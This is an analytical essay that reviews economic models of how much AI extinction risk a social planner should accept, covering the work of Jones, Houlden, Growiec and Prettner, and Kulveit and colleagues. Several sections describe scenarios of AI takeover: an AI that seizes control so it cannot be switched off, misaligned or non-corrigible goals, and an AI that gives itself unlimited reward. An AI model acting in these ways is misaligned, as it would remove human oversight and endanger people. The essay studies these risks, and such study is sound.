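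That multiplication depends on population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster every year, forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future gives enormous weight to the extra people. To show that low discounting still favours large risks without this effect, Jones adds a simpler example in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan then doubles the population only once, and a planner with no discounting would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it, which is still very high but well below 91%.

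The later version of the model separates the rate at which individuals discount their own later years from the rate at which the planner discounts the welfare of later generations. Tom Houlden explains the change in *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post that summarises and extends Jones's work. Suppose that people discount their own future at 1% and face a 1% yearly chance of death. At a constant level of utility, a lifetime is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of that utility. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015 = 66.7 years, so the cutoff is 1 − 50/66.7 = 25%. According to Jones, the planner still accepts a risk of about 25% when the social discount rate falls to zero. Longer lives make every generation better off by the same proportion, so giving later generations more weight increases humanity's potential gain and potential loss together.

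The 25% cutoff still assumes that lives never get longer without AI. Suppose instead that ordinary medicine would provide the same long lives to everyone born more than 50 years from now. If the planner counts everyone born from today on, with a constant number of births and no gain in consumption, the cutoff falls to about 10% at a social discount rate of 1%, and to about 1% at a rate of 0.1%. A longtermist (someone who gives great weight to the distant future) should then be very cautious again, because AI would benefit only the next two generations or so, while extinction would harm every generation from now on.

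AI could also increase the population by other means, such as settling other planets or creating digital minds. Houlden adds this possibility to the running-time model. If the population grows at rate n while the AI runs, the stopping rule becomes

v(c*) = g/(δ − n)

Population growth (n) directly offsets the extinction hazard (δ). If n is as large as δ, the planner never has a reason to stop, even though humanity would almost certainly die out eventually.

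harsimony finds the same tendency in the one-off model and tries to restrain it by giving less weight to each additional person. In his comparison, AI brings infinite consumption and raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. Adding up everyone's utility gives a cutoff of 52%, making welfare rise with the logarithm of population gives 36%, and a still more cautious function gives 8%. However, the 36% depends on his decision to set today's population to 1, so that its logarithm is zero. He justifies this by saying that adding a constant to utility makes no difference. In this model it does, because the utility of extinction is fixed at zero. With billions of people at the start, faster population growth would add much less in proportion, and the cutoff would be far lower.

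### Growth without AI

In Jones's running-time model, AI is the only source of growth. Houlden instead lets consumption grow at 2% a year after the planner switches the AI off. He also spreads the danger over the years the AI runs. With γ close to 1, 10% growth and a hazard of 1%, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

The change matters even more with γ = 2, because the planner no longer runs the AI at ordinary discount rates. At a discount rate of 2% and with a constant population, the future without AI is again worth 325. The expected loss from a year of AI at a 1% hazard is about 1% of that, or 3.25. In return, consumption is about 8% higher in every later year than it would have been, which is worth only 0.08 × 25 = 2. Jones's running time of four and a half years thus depends on assuming that living standards would otherwise stay at today's level for ever.

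### Waiting and gambling again

Jones concedes that spending on safety might reduce the danger and that it may be best to delay until further reductions are impossible. His cutoffs would then apply to whatever risk remained. That is a sensible defence of the calculation, but it means a risk below the cutoff doesn't by itself justify going ahead today, because adopting the AI now might be better than never having it but worse than waiting ten years.

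Houlden tests this with an AI that produces 30% growth and starts with a hazard of 1% a year. He first considers a six-month pause that reduces the hazard to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause's effect on the discounted value of the future ranges from a loss of around 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. It benefits only planners with a low γ. The losses occur because people have to wait for the benefits of growth.

He then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, and the hazard falls by 10 or 20% for each year of waiting. At 10%, a 5-year pause cuts the hazard from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27%. According to his original table, planners with a higher γ should not pause at all. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind this table. The program had stopped at the best choice among nearby ones and missed better choices further away. With the corrected code, a pause is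 worthwhile in more cases.

When γ = 2, the discount rate is 2% and the hazard falls by 10% a year, starting the AI at once and running it for two and a half years raises expected welfare from 325 to about 329. Waiting 20 years and then running it for eight years raises it to about 332. The wait makes the later run much safer, and a planner with this utility function doesn't lose much by living with 2% growth in the meantime. The original table therefore gave the wrong impression that people who care least about extra consumption have nothing to gain from waiting.

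These calculations assume that time alone makes AI safer, but Houlden thinks a pause would have little effect unless people used it to work on safety. He also points out that his model leaves out the value of learning how dangerous AI is before making an irreversible choice.

Humanity may also face the gamble more than once, and harsimony warns that a society that repeatedly accepts such risks ensures its own ruin. Taking a 29% risk ten times would leave about a 3% chance of survival. But the cutoff changes from one gamble to the next. In the version where individuals discount their own lives at 1%, if each new AI doubled life expectancy again, the planner would accept a 25% risk to go from 100 to 200 years, 17% to go from 200 to 400, and 10% to go from 400 to 800. Accepting all three gives a total risk of 44%. The total could never exceed 50%, however many more doublings were offered, because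 discounting limits the value of even an endless life.

Repeated gambles make extinction certain if the potential gain in welfare can keep multiplying. Someone who maximises expected welfare will accept a 50% chance of extinction for a 50% chance of slightly more than doubling welfare, and will accept the same odds again after every success. Such a sequence of gambles can arise with endless population growth, or with log utility and ever-larger increases in wealth. It doesn't arise for a planner with bounded utility, a stable population and positive discounting.

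### How bad extinction is and who gets the benefits

The cutoff can also be written as the gain from a successful AI divided by the loss from a failed one:

δ* = [U(AI) − U(no AI)] / U(AI)

In the basic case with γ = 2, this is 16.7/341.7. Several objections to Jones's model concern one of these two numbers, so we can work out how much each objection matters.

The loss is the sum of the welfare that people would have enjoyed, so the planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of the population. A good reason to reject this equivalence is that a population can recover from mass death, as Europe's did after the Black Death, but not from extinction. The one-off model has no such recovery. Births are proportional to the number of people alive, so the death of a tenth of the population makes every later generation a tenth smaller. A planner might also think that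 the end of human culture is bad in itself. If extinction is twice as bad as Jones assumes, every cutoff in his table halves, and the 4.9% becomes 2.4%. It would have to be about five times as bad to bring that cutoff down to 1%.

The model also gives everyone the same share of the benefits. This is unlikely, since the owners of AI might capture most of the gains while everybody shares the danger. If only half the population got 10% growth and the other half stayed at 2%, the gain would be half as large and the cutoff would fall to about 2.5%. The people still at 2% would want no risk at all. Redistribution could spread the gains, but the planner would have to be confident that it would happen before taking the risk.

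A more fundamental objection is that nobody can use the spending habits of present-day Americans to value a future that might include digital minds or the settlement of other galaxies. On this view, Jones greatly undervalues what extinction would destroy. How including that future changes the cutoff depends on whether humanity could reach it by a safer route. Suppose that it would add 1,000 to welfare whether or not humanity took this gamble. The gain from AI would still be 16.7, but the loss from extinction would be 1,341.7, and the cutoff would fall to 1.2%. If humanity could reach that future only with the help of AI, the 1,000 would count as part of the gain, and the cutoff would rise to 76%.

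The equations give some results that are less obvious than the general point that nobody should risk much for extra wealth if it has little value. Infinite wealth would justify only two percentage points more risk than 10% growth, and halving the death rate would justify about four times as much risk as infinite wealth. Some readers doubt that the equations add anything. They argue that the general point is obvious and that inventing numbers only makes it look more precise. Jones told SIEPR that both the high log-utility figure and the effect of lower mortality surprised him. He also cautioned that his results are neither a forecast nor a recommendation.

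## When output grows but people do not consume it

In Jones's models, AI either makes everyone richer or kills everyone, and extinction also ends the economy. Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, described similar outcomes, in which civilisation either grows vastly faster or vanishes. His later work with Prettner treats the economy and the people in it separately. After an AI takeover, machines might keep producing and investing with nobody alive to consume anything. Or people might live very well for several decades before a danger they had not noticed kills them.

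### Hardware, software and the human bottleneck

Growiec and Prettner write the economy's output as

Y = F(X, S)

where X is hardware and S is the software, or instructions, that it needs. They leave out manual labour, so hardware is just the capital stock K multiplied by its productivity α. Once transformative AI exists, the instructions are

S = A(hN + ψχK)

The term hN is human thinking, done by N people with average skill h. The machine equivalent is ψχK, computing power χK multiplied by the efficiency ψ of the algorithms running on it. Because these two terms are added, computers can replace people entirely. Before transformative AI, the model combines human and machine instructions with a different function, which requires some of each. A is the general level of technology.

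Suppose that each machine needs one unit of instructions a year and that people can supply 100 units a year in total. People can then run 100 machines, and any others stand idle. If computers can supply 90% of the instructions for each machine but people have to supply the rest, the same people can run 1,000 machines. Output rises tenfold and then stops growing until people become more productive. If computers can supply all of the instructions, this limit disappears, and output can grow in proportion to capital.

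Growiec and Prettner argue that this last step requires an AI takeover. The economy can't produce anything unless someone also manages firms, governs countries and commands armies. If people keep these tasks, they remain the bottleneck, so explosive growth requires AI to make those decisions too. Competition also pushes firms to hand decisions to AI, because a firm that waits for human approval will lose customers to one that doesn't. Growiec and Prettner also expect AI to seek control for its own purposes, because it can pursue almost any open-ended goal better if nobody can switch it off and it has more energy and materials. Neither argument depends on the AI being conscious or hostile.

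### The same plan for a different good

After a takeover, everything depends on what the AI is trying to maximise. A human planner who took extinction into account would maximise

∫ e^(−ρt) M(t) u(C(t)) dt, subject to K̇ = Y − C − dK

where M(t) is the survival probability and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. An AI that cares nothing for people would maximise

∫ e^(−ρt) u(C†(t)) dt, subject to K̇ = Y − C† − dK

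where C† is some other good, such as the paperclips in a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

In the best outcome, which Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", a perfectly aligned AI removes the extinction risk, so M(t) is always 1, and solves the second problem with C in place of C†. If the two AIs have the same technology, discount rate and risk aversion, they will save the same share of output, and figures for output and investment would show the same boom whether people lived in abundance or no longer existed.

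### Five failure modes

In the simplest failure, the AI values only C†, its own good, and diverts all energy and materials to producing it. Output grows as fast as it would in the cornucopia scenario, but human consumption falls to zero and everyone dies at the moment of takeover.

An AI may also aim to increase human consumption but use a definition that omits something vital. Suppose consumption has two parts, C₁ and C₂, where C₂ is something people can't live without, such as fresh water or breathable air, and the AI counts only C₁. Providing C₂ uses resources and adds nothing to the AI's score, so the AI provides none. Output and C₁ grow rapidly, but everyone dies for lack of C₂. If the AI doesn't yet know how to produce C₁ without C₂, people live in luxury until it learns how.

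In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) worry about GDP, a flawed proxy that governments already use. They argue that an economy organised around endless growth would train AI to pursue growth as a goal, and that "the opportunity cost of this growth could be humanity itself". GDP counts a new data centre the same as a new hospital of equal price, so an AI that maximised GDP would have no particular reason to build the hospital.

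A definition of consumption can also be so broad that it includes something lethal. Growiec and Prettner's examples include a blissful, addictive new drug and bacteria that help produce energy from plant matter but kill people. Output grows, and people may consume more than ever, until the lethal good appears and kills them.

Even an AI with the right definition of consumption can overlook dangers that mount as the economy grows. Growth may make a nuclear war or an engineered plague more likely, or poison the environment. It may also damage people's minds by leaving them without purpose or control over their lives. A society that was still in charge could spend more on safety as the danger increased, but an AI that fixed its goals before anyone recognised the danger would not. In one version of this case, the extinction hazard is

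m = ε log C

where C is consumption in multiples of subsistence and ε measures how strongly growth adds to the danger. If C starts at 1 and grows at rate g, the hazard rises by εg every year, and humanity's expected remaining time is √(π/(2εg)). With ε = 0.001 and growth of 30%, the hazard reaches 1.5% a year after 50 years, and humanity can expect to last 72 years. With growth of 5%, it can expect to last 177 years. Output and human consumption both grow until the end, so rising living standards would not show that the AI was safe.

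Finally, the AI may stop working, for example because it finds a way to give itself unlimited reward without doing its job. Output then collapses because people can't operate or repair the machines the AI designed. Human consumption falls too, possibly to a primitive level and amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner leave open whether humanity would survive.

### The probability of doom

Growiec and Prettner arrange these possibilities in a scenario tree with four uncertain steps:

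- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂ is the probability that it takes over, if it arrives.
- p₃ is the probability that its goals are misaligned from the start, if it takes over.
- p₄ is the probability that an initially aligned AI is not corrigible, meaning that it will not correct its goals when conditions change or people learn something new.

The total probability of doom is

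p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%, with 12.5% from an AI that has the wrong goals from the beginning and 6.25% from one that goes wrong later. There is a 50% chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive and growth continues much as before, and a 25% chance that it arrives but doesn't take over, in which case growth speeds up but does not explode. That leaves about a 6% chance of cornucopia.

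Growiec and Prettner also choose sets of four probabilities that roughly reproduce the overall estimates of several well-known people. The sets are illustrations, and Growiec and Prettner warn readers not to attribute them to the people named. As far as they know, nobody has asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

In the illustrations, similar values of p(doom) come with very different chances of cornucopia. One set of probabilities, matched to an overall estimate of 10 to 25% by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.3, p₃ = 0.3 and p₄ = 0.5. It gives a p(doom) of 20% and a 10.5% chance of cornucopia. Another, matched to Elon Musk's estimate of 10 to 20%, has p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.8, p₃ = 0.1 and p₄ = 0.1. It gives a p(doom) of 15% and a 65% chance of cornucopia.

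In the tree, AI poses an existential risk only if it takes over. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that this leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total risk from AI should be higher. They define doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment, but assign both the value of extinction in their welfare calculations.

### Losing influence and income without dying

People could lose control of society without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people's interests largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms need workers, and workers spend their pay on what firms produce. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and allow them a say. If AI does the work,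 firms can stop paying people, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, thanks to shares or state payments, but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy appears to be thriving.

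Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, describe a fictional economy that comes to need no people. Software takes over company management and then almost all other work, and companies that keep human staff go out of business. Automated firms in construction, freight, utilities and manufacturing do business faster with one another than with anyone else, and eventually they form a self-sufficient "production web". It supplies people with cheap goods at first, but later it uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By then people depend on it so heavily that shutting it down could cause decades of hardship and possibly famine.

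Firms that only build more firms might come to dominate because they would outgrow those that serve people. A fully automated economy grows at sa − d, where s is the share of output invested, a is the annual output per unit of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. If a is 0.35 and d is 0.05, the economy grows at 12.5% a year when people consume half of the output and at 30% when firms reinvest all of it.

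Most people might also miss out on the boom even if humans owned all the machines. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect labour's share of income to fall towards zero after transformative AI arrives, while the share of physical capital rises towards 100%. Income from AI software may rise sharply for a while, but software is easy to copy, so in the long run the chips and robots it runs on are scarce and valuable instead.

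Capital ownership is already very unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. To prevent a further rise in inequality, they favour giving everyone a stake in capital or taxing capital to pay for a universal basic income. They also point out that it makes no difference to inequality within a country whether the remaining income goes to foreign owners or to autonomous AI systems.

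### What a single consumer hides

Growiec and Prettner's main model has a single utility function for all of humanity, which depends only on total consumption. The production web fits this model well, because its output can count as C†. Absolute disempowerment fits too, since people die if consumption falls below subsistence. Relative disempowerment fits only in part. The model could include lower human consumption but not the loss of political influence, because a person who consumes the same amount has the same utility with or without a vote.

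A model with a single consumer leaves out concentrated ownership. Suppose 100 people each consume 1, and their utility follows Jones's function with γ = 2, which gives 7 − 1/c for consumption c. AI then raises total consumption from 100 to 10,000, but one owner gets 9,901 and the other 99 people still consume 1 each. Average consumption is now 100, so the model shows utility rising from 6 to 6.99. Average utility across the 100 people rises only to 6.01, a gain about a hundredth as large. A planner who relied on the model would therefore accept far too much risk in return for this boom.

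Growiec and Prettner also give a more general welfare function with a parameter for aversion to inequality. In one version, named after the philosopher John Rawls, only the worst-off person counts, so the boom in this example would add nothing to welfare. But they leave this parameter out of their simulations and say that, if society dislikes inequality, their results understate the harm a misaligned AI could do.

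### Whether full automation requires a takeover

The argument that full automation requires a takeover depends on how often the economy needs a human decision. If a fixed number of officials have to approve every new factory, they will limit growth. But people could set goals, budgets and laws that apply to any number of factories, and then the number of human decisions would not have to grow with output. Suppose this kind of oversight wastes 10% of output. With the numbers used above, a falls from 0.35 to 0.315, and the fastest possible growth falls from 30% to 26.5%.

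Growiec and Prettner could reply that the cost is still too high to last, because a rival who dropped the oversight would be twice as large after 20 years. This is a serious argument, but it depends on competition rather than the production function, and it would be much weaker if governments could impose the same oversight on everyone.

The paper on redistribution, which Growiec and Prettner wrote with Szkróbka, treats automation and takeover as separate. In one of its scenarios, AI performs all essential tasks and growth accelerates, but governments still tax capital and redistribute the proceeds. The scenario tree also includes transformative AI without a takeover, although Growiec and Prettner assume growth would then be slower.

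### Whether people could regain control

Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be permanent because AI's abilities would grow much faster than people's, and because an AI would not let anyone reprogram it. Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment "effectively irreversible" because each loss of influence makes the next one harder to resist. For example, a government might try to protect human jobs, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. Critch and Russell compare people who depend on AI to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up having to protect the trees.

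Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but leave out the feedback that would restrain it. People act on what they expect, as when bank customers withdraw their money because they fear the bank will fail. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could provoke mass opposition and political conflict long before the AI exists. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect competitive pressure to overcome it.

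Jedlička's objection is strongest before a takeover, while strikes, votes and regulation still work, so it is a reason to choose a lower p₂. It gives much less reason to think that people could regain control from an AI that no longer needed them.

A takeover would do considerably less harm if people could later regain control. Suppose that they survive but lose a fixed amount of welfare every year until they regain it. At a discount rate of 2%, a permanent loss is as bad as losing 50 times the annual amount today. With a 2% chance each year of regaining control, the multiple falls to 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25. The chance of regaining control reduces the harm only if people survive the takeover.

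### Death or a smaller share

Growiec and Prettner argue that people will die because they need energy, the supply of energy is finite, and an AI whose objective always favors using more of it will eventually leave none for them. This follows if the objective gives no weight to human consumption and the AI can take all the energy.

A very small weight would change the result. Suppose that the AI gives a weight of w to the utility of human consumption and 1 − w to the utility of its own good, with the same risk aversion γ for both. It will then divide consumption so that

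C/C† = (w/(1 − w))^(1/γ)

With γ = 2, a weight of 1 in 10,000 gives people about 1% of the total. The share is much larger than the weight because the first units of human consumption add so much utility. Even so, a small weight would not save people if the AI's definition of human consumption omitted breathable air.

People might also survive because the AI respects their property. Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual human–TAI economy" (TAI is transformative AI), in which people and AI systems each own capital and the human share of the total gradually vanishes. Human consumption need not fall as that share shrinks. If the two economies start at the same size and the human one grows at 2% a year while the AI one grows at 30%, after 20 years people will have about 0.8% of total output, but about 50% more output than they started with. However, both economies need land, energy and minerals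 from the same planet, and Growiec and colleagues warn that a conflict over these resources could lead a sufficiently capable AI to ignore human property rights.

To see how much is at stake between death and a smaller share, suppose that people now consume all of the economy's output and that its level today is 1. After a takeover, output rises to 100 and people keep 1% of it, so they consume exactly what they do now. Jones's utility functions give the following values:

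| Outcome | Human consumption | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People get all of the output | 100 | 10.6 | 6.99 |
| People keep 1% | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Extinction | none | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 2, people who lose 99% of the output keep 86% of the utility they would have had in cornucopia. Counting them as dead would overstate the loss by a factor of seven. With log utility, they keep 57%, and the same mistake would more than double the estimated loss.

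The result is similar when the comparison is with a future without AI. In Jones's one-off model, with γ = 2, a discount rate of 2% and ordinary growth of 2%, that future is worth 325. A future in which everyone consumes today's amount forever is worth 300, or 8% less, whereas extinction would destroy the whole 325.

The result is sensitive to the share people keep. If they kept 0.1% of the output instead of 1%, they would consume a tenth of what they do now, and the formula for γ = 2 would put their utility at −3, which is worse than extinction. The formula is not reliable at such low incomes, as with the world's poorest people today. But survival with a small share can mean anything from today's standard of living to destitution.

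Kulveit and colleagues would reject the 8% figure in any case. They hold that a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct the world's resources towards goals it chose. In Jones's utility function, this freedom has value only through the consumption it brings. If people also value it for its own sake, the loss is larger than 8%, but how much larger can't be calculated from the wage premiums for dangerous jobs that Jones used to value a year of life.

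## How much takeover risk Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts

Some of the failures that Growiec and Prettner describe kill everyone at the moment of takeover, while in others people have decades of prosperity first. For each kind, they calculate how much risk a planner would accept in exchange for explosive growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove that risk. Their planner is far more cautious than Jones's. At a level of risk aversion they consider realistic, the planner rejects transformative AI if the chance that it kills everyone immediately is above 0.28%.

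### The baseline results

In the baseline, consumption grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover and at 30% a year after one. The discount rate ρ is 3% and γ is 1.5. Utility is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ)

where C is consumption in multiples of subsistence, and extinction counts as zero. With γ = 1.5 the formula becomes 2 − 2/√C, which never exceeds 2. With γ = 1 it becomes log C.

Suppose that AI either kills everyone at takeover or brings cornucopia. The cutoff then follows the same rule as in Jones's one-off model:

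p* = 1 − W(no takeover)/W(cornucopia)

For the other dangers, Growiec and Prettner also look for the point at which the planner is indifferent between having the AI and not having it.

| Danger | Most the planner accepts, γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that everyone dies at takeover | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Certain extinction at a known date | 42 years away | 196 years away | 379 years away |
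| Chance that a non-corrigible AI kills everyone after 50 years, on top of a 0.003% immediate risk | 100% | 1.2% | none |
| Hazard that rises with log consumption | ε = 0.00087 | never | never |
| Hazard that rises to a ceiling | 1.7% a year | 0.009% a year | 0.00004% a year |

One sentence in the paper gives the immediate cutoff as 0.0028%. This is a misprint, since both the results table and the discussion give 0.28%.

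The planner refuses a 1% chance of extinction today but would accept certain extinction in two centuries, because future welfare is discounted. At 3% a year, welfare 196 years from now has a weight of e^(−0.03 × 196), or 0.28%. Utility is close to its ceiling and hardly changes over time, so losing everything after that date is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. Extinction in 50 years is 22% as bad as extinction today, so the planner tolerates about four and a half times the probability. With a discount rate of 0.2%, certain extinction would have to be more than 3,500 years away for the planner to accept it.

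Faster growth raises the immediate cutoff only slightly when γ = 1.5. The cutoff is 0.11% if the economy grows at 5% after the takeover and 0.30% if it grows at 40%. Even infinite consumption would raise it to only about 0.36%. With log utility, the same increase in growth raises the cutoff from 9% to 53%.

Growiec and Prettner also try γ = 0.7. Welfare is infinite whenever (1 − γ)g is greater than ρ, and here (1 − γ)g is 0.3 × 30% = 9%, while ρ is 3%. The planner therefore accepts any immediate risk short of certain extinction. It would even accept certain extinction in 20 years. Growiec and Prettner include values of γ of 1 or less partly because leaders with an unusual appetite for risk may make the actual decision.

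With log utility, cutting the discount rate ρ from 3% to 0.2% raises the highest immediate risk the planner accepts from 45% to 88%, because the boom that follows a successful takeover lasts forever. With γ = 1.5, the same cut lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08%, because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich, as in Jones's model. Growiec and Prettner state that a more patient planner accepts a higher immediate risk, but their own figures show that this depends on γ.

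The choice of γ matters far more than growth or patience. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec 2026), a set of slides from a February seminar, used a baseline of γ = 2 and gave a cutoff of one in 100,000 for immediate risk. The April text of the paper used a baseline of 1.5 and gave a cutoff of about one in 360, which makes the planner roughly 240 times as tolerant. Both values of γ are within the range of published estimates. In the slides, the planner would also accept a 30% immediate risk combined with a 30% later risk, as long as the later extinction came after at least 1,785 years. That can't be right, because the immediate risk alone is thousands of times above the cutoff. The April text replaces this calculation with a different one.

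### When the danger grows with the economy

The planner is strictest about the hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption, m = ε log C. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate g, the hazard after t years is εgt. Adding it up over those years gives εgt²/2, so the survival probability is

M(t) = exp(−εgt²/2)

The sum in the exponent grows without limit, so extinction is eventually certain. Humanity's expected survival time is the area under the survival probability curve, √(π/(2εg)).

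If ε = 0.0001 and growth is 30% a year, the hazard after a century is only 0.3% a year. Humanity has an 86% chance of surviving the first 100 years, a 55% chance of surviving 200 and a 9% chance of surviving 400. Its expected survival time is √(3.14/0.00006), or 229 years.

Growiec and Prettner report that the planner never accepts this hazard when γ is 1.5 or more, but they could not distinguish the cutoff from zero with their numerical method. Solving their equation for γ = 1.5 gives an ε of about 4 in a million, at which humanity could expect to last about 1,100 years.

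This is a much stricter standard than the 196 years for extinction at a known date, because a mounting hazard threatens people from the first day rather than only when that date arrives. The hazard in the simulations also starts above zero. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. The logarithm of 47,000 is 10.8, so with ε = 0.0001 the hazard starts at 0.11% a year. The chance of extinction in the first ten years is then about 1.2%, which is already more than the planner would accept.

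With log utility, the planner accepts an ε of up to 0.00087. At that limit, the hazard would start at 0.9% a year, and humanity could expect to survive for about 52 years after the takeover.

In a milder version, the hazard also rises with consumption but levels off. With γ = 1.5, the planner accepts a ceiling of at most about 0.009% a year, or 1 in 11,000. Extinction is still certain eventually, but humanity could expect to last more than 11,000 years.

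### Paying to make AI safe

If nobody can stop the development of AI, the planner can only choose how much to spend on making it safe. Growiec and Prettner compare a risky AI with a guaranteed cornucopia in which people permanently give up a fixed share of their consumption. They report results only for log utility, because with a higher γ the planner either refuses the AI or would give up almost all consumption for the guarantee.

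The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In the baseline, cornucopia is worth 692 units of utility, so a 10% chance of losing it lowers expected utility by 69.2. At a discount rate of 3%, that one-time loss is equivalent to losing 69.2 × 0.03, or about 2.08, every year. Log utility falls by 2.08 when consumption falls to e^(−2.08), or 12.5%, of what it would otherwise have been, which is a cut of 87.5%.

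The price is 92% for removing certain extinction in 100 years, and 94% for removing both a 10% immediate risk and a 10% chance that a surviving, well-aligned AI goes wrong and kills everyone after 50 years.

These shares are less extreme than they sound, because they apply to consumption that is growing at 30% a year. A society that gave up 87.5% would return to today's consumption in seven years, and from then on it would stay seven years behind a society that gave up nothing. The first years would still be terrible, because consumption would start at an eighth of today's level, too little for many people to survive.

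The reported price for the mounting hazard is more than 99.9% of consumption. But Growiec and Prettner set this hazard at the level where the planner is indifferent between the risky AI and no AI. The price therefore measures how much better cornucopia is than ordinary growth, and any other hazard set at its own point of indifference would give the same figure.

They also claim that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even on the estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts p(doom) below 0.01%. Their calculation uses a 1% chance that the AI is misaligned and a 1% chance that it is not corrigible, and in the baseline the planner would pay 25%. However, the calculation treats the takeover as certain. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 1% chance of taking over. With those two probabilities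 included, the planner would pay about 0.14% of consumption a year.

Even 0.14% comes to roughly $27 billion a year for the United States alone. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of about $50 million for all work on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Willingness to pay is an upper limit on sensible spending, since it assumes the money would remove the risk completely. But the gap is wide enough to support their view that spending was far too low, even for someone who shares LeCun's optimism.

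### Why their planner is stricter than Jones's

With γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk of extinction in return for 10% growth. Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts 0.001% in return for 30% growth. The immediate gamble is the same in both models, and the faster growth should make Growiec and Prettner's planner more willing to take it. The gap arises mainly because the models use different values for a year of life. Neither paper makes this comparison, but combining Jones's value of life with Growiec and Prettner's other numbers shows how much this difference matters.

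From their utility function, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

v(C) = (C^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ−1)

or log C when γ = 1. If C is 47,000, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption with γ = 1, 430 with γ = 1.5 and 47,000 with γ = 2. Jones uses 6 in every case.

In dollars, the higher values are far above anything economists have observed. At annual consumption of $40,000, a value of 430 makes one year of life worth $17 million and the remaining 40 years of an average American's life worth about $690 million. With γ = 2, those 40 years are worth $75 billion. The log-utility value of 11 makes them worth about $17 million, which is roughly comparable to Jones's figure of $10 million.

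The effect on the cutoff is easiest to see with γ = 2. In Growiec and Prettner's version, utility is 1 − 1/C. The constant is worth 1/0.03, or 33.33, and the rest follows as in Jones's one-off model:

W(no takeover) = 33.33 − (1/47,000)/(0.03 + 0.0175) = 33.33 − 0.000448

W(cornucopia) = 33.33 − (1/47,000)/(0.03 + 0.30) = 33.33 − 0.000064

The gain from AI is 0.000384, and dividing it by 33.33 gives the highest takeover risk the planner accepts, 0.00115%. The gain is small because people already have all but one part in 47,000 of the utility that consumption can ever provide.

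In Jones's version, today's consumption is 1 and utility is 7 − 1/c. With the same growth and discount rates,

W(no takeover) = 7/0.03 − 1/0.0475 = 233.3 − 21.1 = 212.3

W(cornucopia) = 7/0.03 − 1/0.33 = 233.3 − 3.0 = 230.3

p* = 1 − 212.3/230.3 = 7.8%

People now have six sevenths of the possible utility. The missing share is thousands of times larger than in the other version, and so is the cutoff.

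Growiec and Prettner's normalisation assumes that a life at bare subsistence is exactly as good as no life, and that any consumption above subsistence makes life worth living. This is a reasonable starting point, but the problem is that they set consumption at 47,000 times subsistence. If an average American consumes $40,000 a year, that puts subsistence at 85 cents a year. The 47,000 would make more sense as a person's annual consumption in dollars, with subsistence at one dollar a year. If subsistence is $1,000 a year, which is still very little, the same American consumes 40 times subsistence. The table compares the three calibrations, all with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

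| γ | Value of a year of life if C = 47,000 | Cutoff | Value if C = 40 | Cutoff | Jones's value | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 3.7 | 69% | 6 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 10.6 | 10% | 6 | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 39 | 1.4% | 6 | 8% |

Jones's normalisation assumes that evidence about small risks to individuals also holds for extinction. When γ = 2, it also gives the very poor negative utility, which Growiec and Prettner's normalisation avoids. A planner can combine the two normalisations, with zero utility at $1,000 and a value of 6 at $40,000, if γ is about 1.25. The cutoff is then about 26%.

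The 430 comes from the level of subsistence, and a different level would give a completely different number. Growiec and Prettner could argue that a value far above 6 is appropriate because extinction is much worse than the sum of individual deaths. They may be right, but they didn't derive the 430 from that argument.

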